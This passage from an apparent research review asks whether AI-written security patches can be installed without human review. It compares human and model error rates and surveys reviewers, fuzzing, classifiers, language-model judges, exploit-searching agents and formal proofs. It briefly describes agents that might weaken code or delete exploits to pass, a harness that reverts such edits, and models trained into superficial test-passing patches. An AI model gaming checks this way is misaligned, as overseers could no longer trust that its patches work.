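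The closest public records are the many agent pull requests that people merge with little sign of having read them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4 per cent of agent pull requests had no recorded human review. Developers may still have read some of these, since they can read a short change and merge it without leaving a comment. The pull requests include features and routine maintenance as well as fixes, and the projects did not adopt special safeguards to make up for the missing review.

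Some companies may already install machine-written security patches on their own systems without reading them, where outsiders cannot observe the practice. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and can propose fixes, had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. It did not report how carefully the customers reviewed the patches or how many of the vulnerabilities stayed fixed.

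## Human fixes and human review as the standard of comparison

The usual alternative to installing a machine-written patch without review is to wait for one that a person has written or approved, but people also get patches wrong. A machine that gets one patch in ten wrong would be an improvement if programmers get one in five wrong, but not if they get one in fifty wrong.

### How often developers' fixes are wrong

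*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined a sample of fixes that developers had made after release to Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system, and found that at least 14.8 to 24.4 per cent were incorrect and had affected users. The rate was 39 per cent for concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. The developers and reviewers behind the incorrect fixes usually didn't know the code well enough, and 27 per cent of these fixes came from someone who had never worked on the files before.

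The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes a broader estimate by the software-quality specialist Capers Jones. According to Jones, roughly 7 per cent of repairs add a new defect, rising to more than 20 per cent for some very complex and badly structured programs.

The largest count for security patches comes from *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017), which matched 3,094 publicly listed vulnerabilities to the code changes that fixed them in 682 open-source projects. The study then searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same vulnerability or the first fix. Developers had made several changes spread over more than a day for 440 vulnerabilities, and Li and Paxson read a random sample of 50 of these cases.

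In 26 of the 50 cases, the first fix left part of the vulnerability open. In 17 it introduced a new error, and 4 cases are counted in both groups. The other 11 had only harmless follow-ups, such as added documentation. Scaling up to all 3,094 vulnerabilities, Li and Paxson estimated that about 7 per cent of security fixes were incomplete and 5 per cent introduced new errors. Allowing for overlap, about 11 per cent had at least one of the two problems. That is close to the one in eight that Trail of Bits reports from its consulting work.

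The true rate is probably higher, because the search missed mistakes that nobody had noticed and corrections whose descriptions mentioned neither the vulnerability nor the earlier fix. Developers took a median of 33 days to correct a fix that had caused a new error, but about six months to correct an incomplete one, probably because a remaining vulnerability is harder to notice than a broken feature.

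Developers often split a fix across several patches on purpose, so counting every bug that took more than one patch would overstate how often their first fix is wrong. Li and Paxson cite an earlier finding that over a quarter of fixes in three open-source projects needed more than one patch. In their own data, 22 per cent of vulnerabilities had several changes, about twice the share with a faulty first fix.

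### How security fixes go wrong

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, collected 26 faulty security fixes in the Linux kernel by searching 17 bug trackers and vulnerability databases for the words "incomplete" and "incorrect". A sample found this way shows what kinds of mistakes the developers made, but not how often fixes are faulty.

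Some developers addressed the crash rather than its cause. One fix removed a check that was halting the kernel, which created a new vulnerability that made the kernel free the same memory twice. Other developers understood the cause but missed the same flaw elsewhere. One fix corrected several file systems but not tmpfs, which keeps files in memory. Others made a mistake while writing the fix. One developer cleared the wrong one of two similarly named fields, so the kernel kept leaking data for another 1,564 days.

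Agents on PatchBench and in Team Atlanta's audit also made many mistakes of the first kind, such as adding a guard where the program crashed, so these mistakes are not unique to language models. Liu and colleagues also searched the kernel for code that resembled the flawed code in 1,615 known vulnerabilities. They found two incomplete fixes that nobody had reported, which supports the view that counts based on noticed mistakes are too low.

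### Attacks through holes that developers had already patched

Google's Project Zero team found that many zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before a patch is available, were variants of older bugs. The team's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) reported that 25 per cent of that year's zero-days were closely related to publicly known vulnerabilities. Stone (2022) found that at least 9 of the 18 zero-days detected in the first half of 2022 were variants of vulnerabilities that developers had already patched. For all of 2022, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reported that 17 of 41 zero-days, or 41 per cent, were variants of known vulnerabilities.

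Stone describes patches for Windows and the Chromium browser that blocked the original exploit's route but left the root cause in place, so attackers reached it by another route. In Apple's iOS, developers stopped a buffer overflow by checking that a size was not too large, but did not check whether it was too small. A bug in the browser engine WebKit came back even though developers had fixed it properly in 2013, because a later change undid the fix in 2016.

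These percentages are shares of attacks, not patches. Suppose developers patch 5,000 vulnerabilities in a year and leave 100 of them (2 per cent) partly open. If attackers exploit 17 of those 100 and 24 unrelated bugs, variants make up 41 per cent of the attacks even though 98 per cent of the patches were good. The figures do show that attackers exploit incomplete patches. Google notes that the share may have risen partly because defenders had become better at recognising variants.

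*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a more recent Google count, lists 90 zero-days for 2025. It reports at least 60 for every year since 2021, so it must use a wider definition than the count that found 41 for 2022, and the two can't be combined into a trend.

Google calls a patch complete only if it is correct, meaning that nobody can still exploit the vulnerability, and comprehensive, meaning that it covers every place where the same flaw occurs. Benchmarks rarely test whether a patch is comprehensive. An agent's patch could pass every check on PatchBench and still leave an identical bug in a neighbouring file.

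### A pilot study of patching with and without an assistant

In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in which the same people repair vulnerabilities both by hand and with a language model. They expected the model to make people faster but also to lead to more "fake fixes", which pass the functional tests without removing the vulnerability. Their June paper describes the planned experiment and reports the results of a pilot with eight PhD students who had basic to intermediate Python experience.

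Each student repaired two practice programs and then four more, two by hand and two with the assistant, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The programs contained real vulnerabilities from open-source Python projects. The students received a description of what each program should do, but not the type or location of the flaw. They had 20 minutes per program and could run the visible tests, which covered normal functions and one specific exploit, as often as they liked. After the final submission, the researchers ran hidden tests that attacked the same vulnerability in other ways.

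| Result, out of 16 attempts each | By hand | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |
| Passed the functional tests | 9 | 8 |
| Passed the functional tests and all security tests | 7 | 8 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |

In the pilot, both fake fixes came from people working alone, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. Still, the result shows that human programmers can overfit too, as the students in Smith and colleagues' study did. Two of the nine handwritten patches that passed the functional tests left the program insecure.

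The participants said they knew little about the databases and vulnerabilities involved, so they relied on the model and trusted its output with little checking. They also noticed that changing a single line could sometimes make the visible tests pass. For the main study, Biolo and colleagues plan to recruit 60 freelance developers, allow them 30 minutes per program and offer a choice of three models.

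The experiment tests how people write patches, not how they review them, although anyone who uses an assistant has to judge its suggestions. Biolo and colleagues summarise earlier studies that disagree about how well people do this. Perry and colleagues found that 47 participants using an early OpenAI model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. Sandoval and colleagues found only marginal differences among 58 participants. In a study of 25 people by Asare and colleagues, GitHub Copilot improved security on the harder of two problems.

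### How often reviewers notice a vulnerability

Experiments on code review offer more direct evidence. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), researchers asked developers to review a code change and told them only that the study was about improving code review. The change contained an ordinary bug and one of two vulnerabilities caused by unchecked input, and it showed everything a reviewer needed to find the vulnerability. After the review, the researchers told the developers that the change contained a vulnerability and let them look again.

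*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) reports in its summary that developers often missed a vulnerability the first time they reviewed the code, although it was a common kind that is easy to detect. Many of those who missed it found it once they knew it was there, so they had the skill to see it but had not been looking for it.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether telling reviewers to focus on security would help them detect vulnerabilities. Of the 150 participants, 71 per cent had at least three years of professional experience. The instruction made reviewers eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers tailored it to the change and its vulnerabilities.

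If "eight times" refers to the probability, reviewers without the instruction succeeded at most one time in eight, since a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. If it refers to the odds, as in many statistical models, it could mean, for example, a rise in the success rate from 30 to 77 per cent. Either way, a review protects much better against security flaws when the reviewer is looking for them.

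Someone reviewing a security patch already has security in mind, which should help. But the reviewer's task is harder than the participants' was. The participants had to spot a flaw in the code in front of them, whereas an incomplete patch may look fine and leave the flaw in code it doesn't touch. None of these experiments measured what share of wrong machine-written security patches reviewers stop.

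The expert audit of patches for the AIxCC bugs doesn't show how many wrong patches human reviewers miss either. The experts read the patches carefully and caught many wrong ones that had passed the automatic checks, but their own verdicts were the standard of correctness, so the audit had no way to detect their mistakes.

### What an imperfect reviewer adds

A reviewer works like an extra test, so even one who misses many errors can raise the share of installed patches that are correct. Let p be the share of test-passing patches that are correct, and s the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer never rejects a correct patch, the formula for passing tests gives the share of approved patches that are correct, with p in place of c and 1 − s in place of e.

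| Correct before review (p) | Reviewer stops 25% of wrong patches | Stops 50% | Stops 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 75% | 88% |
| 80% | 84% | 89% | 95% |
| 95% | 96% | 97% | 99% |

If 60 per cent of patches are correct, a reviewer who catches half of the wrong ones prevents 20 bad installs per 100 patches reviewed. If 95 per cent are correct, the same reviewer prevents only two or three, for about the same work and delay. Review therefore loses much of its value as machines improve, even if the reviewers get no worse.

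### Is judging a patch as hard as writing one?

The original 1Password paper argues that reviewing AI patches for complex vulnerabilities may waste effort. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, it says that confirming with confidence that such a patch is fully correct often requires at least as much understanding as writing a good one. It predicts that reviewers will spend most of their time rejecting bad code.

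Reviewing a machine's patches saves time only if review is fast enough and enough of the patches are correct. Suppose a programmer needs 10 hours to write a fix, or 4 hours to review a machine's patch, and writes the fix from scratch after rejecting a bad one. If 26 per cent of patches are correct, as in the 1Password study, the expected time is 4 + 0.74 × 10 = 11.4 hours, which is longer than writing the fix without the machine. If 60 per cent are correct, it is 8 hours. In general, review saves time only if the ratio of reviewing time to writing time is less than the fraction of patches that are correct, so it can't save time when reviewing a patch takes as long as writing one.

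This calculation somewhat understates the value of review, because a programmer who has spent four hours on a bad patch has learned a lot about the bug. Rejecting a patch can also take less work than approving one, because a single visible flaw is enough to reject it, while approving it with confidence requires considering every way it might fail. A reviewer could reject the patch that removed nDPI's code for reading encrypted connections without deep study, and also the patches that stopped infinite loops by capping the number of repetitions. But a reviewer would have to know how the compiler packs arguments to see that the mruby guard was in the wrong place.

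A quick review can therefore filter out crude mistakes. That is compatible with 1Password's argument, which is about how much work it takes to be sure a patch is correct. For a company that would otherwise install the patch unread, an hour of review that stops a third of the bad patches may be well worth it. But crude mistakes will probably also be the first to disappear as models improve, and the remaining errors would be the ones a quick review is least able to catch.

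### Volume and misplaced trust

Patches also wait before review begins. Suppose patches arrive at random and a team can review five a day on average. In the simplest queueing model, the average number of days from arrival to decision is one divided by the team's spare capacity, which is five minus the average number of patches that arrive each day.

| Patches arriving per day | Average time to a decision |
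|---|---|
| 4 | 1 day |
| 4.5 | 2 days |
| 4.9 | 10 days |
| more than 5 | the backlog keeps growing |

A modest increase in volume can therefore add a long delay, and Project Glasswing's reports have already overloaded some maintainers. A team can shorten the queue by reading less carefully, which lowers s. People merge many agent pull requests without recorded review, which suggests that some teams do this, although most of those changes are not security patches.

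Warnings may not be enough to keep reviewers alert. Biolo and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues, who gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT that deliberately recommended MD5, an outdated and insecure hashing method. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame the participants' reliance on ChatGPT. Professionals working on their own code may be more sceptical. When Steenhoek and colleagues watched 17 professional developers use an AI repair tool, only 25 per cent of its fixes were useful without significant problems, and many were placeholders instead of working code. Fixes that bad give reviewers little reason to trust the tool, so misplaced trust is probably a greater risk with a tool that is right nine times out of ten.

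### Why human and machine error rates do not line up

Several differences make it unsound to compare the 11 per cent of human security fixes that went wrong with the 39 per cent of Codex's patches that stopped the PoC but failed PatchBench's checks. The two figures therefore do not show that Codex's error rate is three and a half times the human one.

PatchBench searched hard for errors, while Li and Paxson could count only those that someone had noticed and corrected. The same search of the human fixes would almost certainly find more. PatchBench also excluded bugs with a proper fix at the crash site, whereas Li and Paxson included bugs of every kind, and the median security fix in their data changed only seven lines.

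The human fixes had also been through whatever review their projects required, and the agents' patches had not. Suppose 20 per cent of programmers' first drafts are wrong and reviewers reject half of the wrong ones. Then 11 per cent of the approved patches are wrong, which matches Li and Paxson's figure. An agent whose patches were wrong 20 per cent of the time would look much worse than these programmers, even though their first drafts were wrong just as often.

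Many benchmarks also use the developers' fix as the definition of a correct patch. This sets the human error rate to zero, even though METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the merged human fixes they reviewed.

A fair comparison would give people and machines the same vulnerabilities and judge their patches by the same hidden tests. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary software changes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared follow-up fixes within the same projects, but the agents and people worked on different tasks. Sajadi and colleagues, cited by Biolo and colleagues, compared people and machines on the same issues, more than 20,000 in all. Llama 3.3, working alone, introduced about nine times as many new vulnerabilities as the human developers. It is an older open-weight model and had no agent's tools, so the ratio for current agents could be very different. Biolo and colleagues'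 planned main study will use the same vulnerabilities and hidden tests in both conditions, but none of its patches will come from a model working alone.

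## Experiments on automatic checks that could replace a reviewer

An automatic check could do a reviewer's job without the wait if it rejected enough wrong patches and kept most of the correct ones. Researchers have tried checks that run the patched program on new inputs, classifiers and language models that read the patch, agents that attack the patched program, and formal proofs.

### How good a check has to be

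On PatchBench, 61 per cent of Codex's patches that stopped the PoC were correct. Suppose a further check keeps 90 per cent of correct patches and rejects 80 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100 such patches, it would accept about 55 of the 61 correct ones and 8 of the 39 wrong ones, so about 88 per cent of the accepted patches would be correct. To raise that to 99 per cent while still keeping 90 per cent of correct patches, the check would have to reject about 98.6 per cent of wrong ones.

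| Wrong patches rejected | Correct share if the check keeps 90% of correct patches | Correct share if it keeps 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 61% |
| 80% | 88% | 80% |
| 95% | 97% | 94% |
| 98.6% | 99% | 98% |

A check that keeps half of the correct patches and half of the wrong ones leaves the share at 61 per cent, as a coin toss would. At high rejection rates, false rejection barely affects the share, but it leaves more vulnerabilities open until a person can deal with them.

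### Generated inputs and crash detectors

In *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair*, Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues (2017) present Opad, a tool that fuzzes a patched program, starting from the inputs in the developers' tests. It checks only for crashes and memory errors, so nobody has to supply expected outputs. Opad rejects a patch if some input causes a crash or memory error in the patched program but not in the original. A stricter rule that also counted inputs on which both versions failed would have rejected correct patches for 53 per cent of the bugs, because large programs contain other faults that the patch was not meant to fix.

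This rule has a drawback for security. Opad ignores any variant of the PoC that crashes the program both before and after the patch, so it can detect regressions but not incomplete fixes.

Opad caught 321 of 427 overfitting patches (75 per cent) from GenProg, AE, Kali and SPR. However, 248 of the 321 were for a single bug in libtiff. On the other bugs, it caught 73 of 179, or 41 per cent. It also rejected correct patches for 3 of 13 bugs, including the libtiff bug. The faulty version of libtiff stopped early, while the correctly patched version kept running until an outdated internal check halted it.

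SPR fixed 11 bugs without Opad and 12 with Opad's crash detector. With the memory checks added, it fixed 10, because they rejected correct patches for two PHP bugs.

Opad did worse in a later test. In *Attention*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) adapted it to Java and ran it on 1,988 new patches, 83 of them correct. It caught 14 per cent of the wrong patches with one test generator and 18 per cent with another. It also rejected 14 and 21 per cent, respectively, of 796 fixes by the projects' own developers. The generators derived their tests from the faulty program, so a fix that rightly changed the program's assumptions could fail them. The researchers expect this problem to grow as repair tools write more complicated patches.

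The more recent *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* used far more fuzzing. Codex and a research agent called Kumushi, both running GPT-5.2, wrote 349 patches that stopped the PoC and passed the project's tests. Twelve hours of fuzzing per bug exposed 44 of them as faulty. Reviewers then read the other 305 without knowing which agent wrote each one, and judged that 57 (19 per cent) treated the symptom instead of the root cause.

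If all these verdicts are right, the fuzzing caught 44 of 101 wrong patches and raised the share of correct patches from 71 to 81 per cent. The reviewers were graduate students with experience in security research. They did not have to demonstrate an attack on the 57 patches they faulted, so some of those may be safe in practice.

### Classifiers that read the patch

A classifier can judge a patch in seconds without running any code from the program. *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2019) describes one called ODS. Trained on 10,302 labelled examples, ODS estimates the probability that a patch is overfitting from 202 features, such as whether the patch adds a condition or uses a local variable. In the paper's own test, ODS caught 70.0 per cent of overfitting patches, and 94.7 per cent of the patches it rejected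 were overfitting.

Yang, Wang and colleagues reran ODS on 1,309 patches from a tool whose output it had not been trained on. Only 46 were correct. ODS rejected 82 per cent of the wrong patches but also 70 per cent of the correct ones, so the share of correct patches rose only from 3.5 per cent in the full set to 5.8 per cent among those it accepted. It also rejected more than 40 per cent of developers' fixes, even though all the correct patches in its training data were written by developers.

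One weakness of judging patches by their text is that small edits can have large effects. Replacing an if condition with "false" has the same effect as deleting the block under it, yet the three similarity measures in the study by Yang, Wang and colleagues scored the two edits very differently.

Williams and colleagues argue that most tests of patch detectors use an artificial mix of patches, pooled from many sources and sometimes with human fixes added. They instead used two collections of patches from repair tools run under equal conditions: 819 from ten older tools, and 170 from RepairLLaMA, which uses a language model. They tried six detectors, including two that run the program, but left one out of the main comparison because it crashed on more than half of the older tools' patches.

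The table shows two detectors. LLM4PatchCorrect, a classifier built on a language model, rejected more wrong patches than any other detector, and Invalidator, which runs extra tests, kept more correct ones than any other.

| Detector and patches | Correct patches kept | Wrong patches rejected | Correct share, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PatchCorrect, older tools | 45% | 87% | 16% → 40% |
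| LLM4PatchCorrect, RepairLLaMA | 37% | 77% | 37% → 49% |
| Invalidator, older tools | 92% | 35% | 16% → 21% |
| Invalidator, RepairLLaMA | 89% | 12% | 37% → 38% |

Both detectors improved the mix less on the language model's patches, which are the more relevant ones today.

Williams and colleagues also compared the detectors with a developer who reads patches in random order until there is a 95 per cent chance of having seen a correct one. They conclude that random selection "outperforms" the detectors on 71 to 96 per cent of bugs, depending on the detector. That overstates the result, because the count includes ties. They also assume that a developer using a detector reads every wrong patch it let through before reaching a correct one.

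Still, for 13 of the 16 bugs whose patches were all correct, at least one detector rejected every patch, leaving none to use.

In *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness Assessment*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report better results from more than 500 trained models, one of which filtered out 87 per cent of overfitting patches. They used 2,274 patches from over 30 tools, all for bugs in Defects4J. ODS had also performed well on similar data, but did worse on patches from an unfamiliar tool.

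### Attacking the patched program

A working attack on a patched program is much stronger evidence than a classifier's score, because it shows the vulnerability is still there. *P2Patch* describes a system that uses a language-model agent to search for such attacks.

1. The attacking agent turns the vulnerability report into a working exploit.
2. A second agent patches the program until the exploit fails.
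3. The attacking agent looks for a different exploit of the same vulnerability that works on the patched program.
4. If it finds one, the exploit becomes a permanent test, and the second agent has to improve the patch. This can happen up to four times.

A separate program runs every exploit and records whether it worked, failed or gave no clear result, so a broken build can't count as a successful repair. The program also undoes the change if the attacking agent tries to weaken the code or the patching agent tries to delete an exploit.

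The Java library plexus-utils had the kind of gap this search might find. If an archive contained a file named "../escape.txt", the library would unpack it outside the folder the user chose. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path began with the folder's path. But the check only compared characters, so if the folder was /tmp/x/target, the path /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f also passed, and an attacker could still write to a neighbouring folder. The developers fixed this in 2025 by including the slash after the folder's name in the comparison.

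In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, played both roles on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs. In 41 runs (41 per cent), the attacking agent got past a patch that had already stopped the first exploit. Later rounds were no safer. The agent found another way in on 4 of the 8 runs that reached the fourth round. The system checked that each new exploit worked but not that it differed in substance from earlier ones, so the 41 per cent figure may overstate how often the agent found a different route.

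To grade the final patches, the researchers wrote other exploits by hand that the official fix blocks and kept them from both agents.

| Procedure | Average share of held-out exploits blocked | Vulnerabilities with all of them blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One repair attempt, no exploit | 78.1% | 65 of 101 |
| Full P2Patch procedure | 84.7% | 76 of 101 |

P2Patch accepted 98 patches, 22 of which did not achieve full coverage. The cost per vulnerability rose from $0.45 to $2.09. With a stronger model, GLM 5.2, as both attacker and patcher, average coverage rose to 92.1 per cent.

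For 40 of the vulnerabilities, the researchers had exploits that still worked after the official fix. P2Patch's patches blocked 62.5 per cent of these exploits, up from 42.1 per cent, so they stopped some attacks that the developers' own fixes did not.

Two human reviewers had the final say on every patch, so these results did not come from a fully automatic system. The reviewers rejected only one of Haiku's patches, but 26 of the 92 GPT-5.6-luna patches that had passed all the automatic checks. They looked for unintended changes in behaviour, weakened security checks and new risks, which a search for ways around the patch can easily miss.

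### Language models as judges

A language model can also read a patch and decide whether it is correct. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, tested this at Google on 115 patches for 48 bugs that memory checkers and similar tools had found. All the patches made the failing test pass. For each bug, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of requirements for a valid fix, two developers corrected the list, and Gemini then judged each patch against it.

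After discussion, three human raters agreed on which patches were valid. The judge accepted 93 per cent of the valid patches, and 65 per cent of all the patches it accepted were valid. Together with the study's measure of agreement beyond chance, these figures imply that about 38 per cent of the original patches were valid and that the judge rejected about 69 per cent of the invalid ones. Among patches on which the raters had agreed from the start, 80 per cent of those the judge accepted were valid.

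This set-up cannot be used on a new vulnerability, because Gemini drafted the requirements from the developers' fix. Even with that fix, 44 of its 50 drafts needed correction. Human judges also need a shared list of requirements. In a preliminary study, three raters who each wrote their own requirements agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, but three new raters using shared lists agreed well.

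*PATCHEVAL* (2025) reports that model judges agreed with the PoC and test results about 80 per cent of the time, and sometimes rejected a valid patch because it looked different from the developers' fix. In a test described in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, Meta's judge rejected 72 unacceptable patches and 11 acceptable ones. Meta had tuned it to show engineers fewer bad patches.

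A system can also decline bugs that it is unlikely to fix. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 174 human-reported bugs at Google. Before any repair, a model estimated the chance of success from the bug report alone, and the system skipped bugs below a threshold. After the repair, the system ran tests. A model then described what a correct fix should do, without seeing the real fix, and judged the patch against that description.

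| Policy | Proposed patches that passed a held-out test |
|---|---|
| Propose every patch | 11% |
| Skip doubtful bugs | 21% |
| Reject doubtful patches | 29% |
| Both, moderate thresholds | 35% |
| Both, strict thresholds | 53% |

The strict policy proposed patches for fewer bugs, and almost half of those patches still failed. On 198 Java crashes caused by missing values, rejecting doubtful patches raised the success rate from 38 to 62 per cent. A patch counted as a success if a person had confirmed the fix. Google designed these policies to save reviewers' time, and they seem well suited to it. A company that wanted to install patches unread could use the same method to send hard bugs to a person, but it would need far higher success rates on the rest.

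### Proof that a patch meets a specification

With a sound proof checker, a wrong patch can get through only if the specification, or an assumption about the surrounding program, is wrong.

Suppose someone specifies that an unpacking program must never write a file outside the chosen folder. A program that unpacks nothing satisfies this, so they also have to specify which files should appear and what they should contain. If they define "inside the folder" as "the path begins with the folder's path", the flawed 2016 fix for plexus-utils will pass the check, because the specification contains the same mistake.

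Existing repair tools mostly take the specification as given. *Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs* (2025) describes a repair tool for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The tool finds suspicious lines, has a model propose replacements and accepts the first one that the verifier can prove, with up to three tries per line. It assumes the program has only one bug and a correct specification.

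*Automated Repair of OpenID Connect Programs (Extended Version)* (2025) presents AuthFix, a tool that repairs code for logging in to one website with an account from another. AuthFix translates each candidate program into a Petri net, a mathematical model of states and the steps between them, and checks the model against a specification. If the check fails, AuthFix uses the sequence of steps that violated the specification to guide the next attempt. The approach is promising for login code because many programs follow the same public standard, so one specification might serve them all. The check's reliability depends on how faithfully the Petri net represents the code.

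Requiring a proof can also exclude good patches, because a verifier may fail to prove a correct program within the time allowed. The tool then moves on to another candidate or gives up.

Most software has no formal specification, and writing one can be difficult even for experts. In *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair*, a 2025 paper from Oracle Labs, Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues report that JML, a specification language for Java, was not expressive enough for their needs. Their repair methods did well on standard benchmarks, but the researchers found that no existing technique worked on the realistic defects they saw in industry.

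Language models could write the specifications instead. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, proofs were rarely the obstacle, but almost half of the specifications that a model wrote from bug reports failed an audit. The main difficulty with a new vulnerability is therefore getting the specification right.

Partial specifications can help even without a proof. Chandramohan and colleagues found that such specifications led models to write better unit tests. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), a model writes conditions that should hold at points inside a program, and running the program shows which ones fail. This helped a model repair short programming exercises, but the researchers judged the repairs by tests, so a passing patch could still be wrong.

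### Why several checks can miss the same patch

The next table applies some of the measured rates to PatchBench's 61 per cent. The rates come from different kinds of bugs and patches, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Check | Correct patches kept | Wrong patches rejected | Correct share, starting from 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidator on RepairLLaMA's patches | 89% | 12% | 61% |
| Opad in Java, better result | 98% | 14% | 64% |
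| LLM4PatchCorrect on RepairLLaMA's patches | 37% | 77% | 72% |
| Twelve hours of fuzzing | not measured | 44% | at most 73% |
| Google's judge with corrected requirements | 93% | about 69% | about 82% |

None of these checks comes close to rejecting 98.6 per cent of wrong patches, so an obvious idea is to combine several. If three checks each keep 90 per cent of correct patches and reject 80 per cent of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent, together they raise the share of accepted patches that are correct to 99 per cent. But if none of the three can detect a particular tenth of the wrong patches, at least that tenth will pass, compared with 0.8 per cent if their mistakes were independent, even though each check still rejects 80 per cent of wrong patches overall.

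| Checks a patch must pass | Correct share, independent mistakes | Correct share, a tenth invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 97% | 92% |
| 3 | 99% | 92% |

When the checks share a blind spot, the third catches almost no wrong patches that the first two missed. It still rejects correct patches, and the three checks together keep only 73 per cent of the correct ones.

Williams and colleagues found this kind of overlap between real detectors. The classifiers also rejected the vast majority of the wrong patches that the program-running detectors caught. Requiring a patch to pass both kinds would therefore catch few wrong patches beyond those the classifiers already catch. It would also discard many correct patches, because both classifiers rejected 51 that the program-running detectors recognised as correct.

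Checks often miss the same flaws because they rely on the same evidence. A PoC, a fuzzer that starts from it and a memory checker all depend on the program failing visibly, so none of them will detect a missing permission check. In one P2Patch run, the first exploit led the patching agent to close one route for writing files outside a folder. The attacking agent found no way around the patch, but the held-out exploits got past it. A single repair attempt without any exploit had produced a broader fix.

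Google's judge in *Abstain and Validate* has a similar weakness. It writes its description of a correct fix after reading the bug report and the files that the repair agent changed. If the agent changed the wrong file, as in the mruby case, the judge may never read the code where the fault began.

A check's blind spots can also grow if developers use it to train the repair model. Le and colleagues warn that every wrong patch a test accepts trains the model to write similar superficial patches. The check's measured error rate would then be out of date, because the model would produce more of the wrong patches the check misses.

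Even if a check were good enough, it would be hard to prove. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it rejects at least 98.6 per cent of wrong patches, researchers would have to run it on about 210 wrong patches and see it reject every one. Codex's entire run on PatchBench produced only 81 wrong patches that stopped the PoC.

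## Records of attacks on unpatched software and of patches that did harm

People who install patches without reading them close security holes sooner, but they will also install some bad patches. Security companies publish a lot of data about attacks on unpatched holes, though some of its biases overstate the attacks and others understate them. There is far less data about the damage that bad patches do.

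### Writing, reviewing and installing a fix

A machine stays exposed until a working fix is installed, so exposure time includes writing, reviewing, releasing and installing the fix. Few projects record when writing ended and review began. The AIxCC systems of 2025 averaged 45 minutes per patch. Maintainers averaged two weeks, including any review, for the serious Project Glasswing bugs they had patched by 2026. Much of those two weeks was probably waiting, since aiohttp's maintainers needed only hours for their fixes. None of these figures measures review time separately, and review is the step skipped when a patch is deployed unread.

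Installation usually takes longer. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists vulnerabilities that attackers have used in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the listed vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, and that the median time to do so rose from 32 to 43 days. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of 9 days from records that the security company Qualys supplied for Verizon's analysis. The credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

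| Source | What it times | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Qualys, 2025 | From detecting a CISA-listed vulnerability on a system to closing it there | 9 days |
| Verizon, 2025 | Until an organisation has fully resolved a CISA-listed vulnerability | 43 days |
| Moody's, data from February 2026 | From public disclosure to patching, for vulnerabilities with known attacks | 87 days |
| Moody's, data from February 2026 | The same, for vulnerabilities without known attacks | 107 days |

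The units explain part of the difference. If a company fixes 99 of its 100 computers in nine days and the last one in six weeks, its median is nine days when each computer counts separately. Fully resolving the vulnerability still takes six weeks. Moody's also measures from disclosure, which may be well before a company detects the problem on its own systems.

In the Qualys data, 35 per cent of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the vulnerability, up from 27 per cent in 2024. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can close the gap. Qualys sells automated repair, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But most of this delay comes after a vendor has released a fix, so machine-written patches would not remove it.

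Skipping review therefore helps some defenders much more than others. If a fix takes two weeks to reach users, including three days of review, and users take another 43 days to install it, skipping review cuts the total from 57 days to 54. A company that runs its own website can install a patch within minutes, so review may account for most of its delay.

### How soon attacks begin

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, measures the average time from a patch's release to the first known attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports averages of 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the negative figure to mean that attacks routinely begin before a patch exists.

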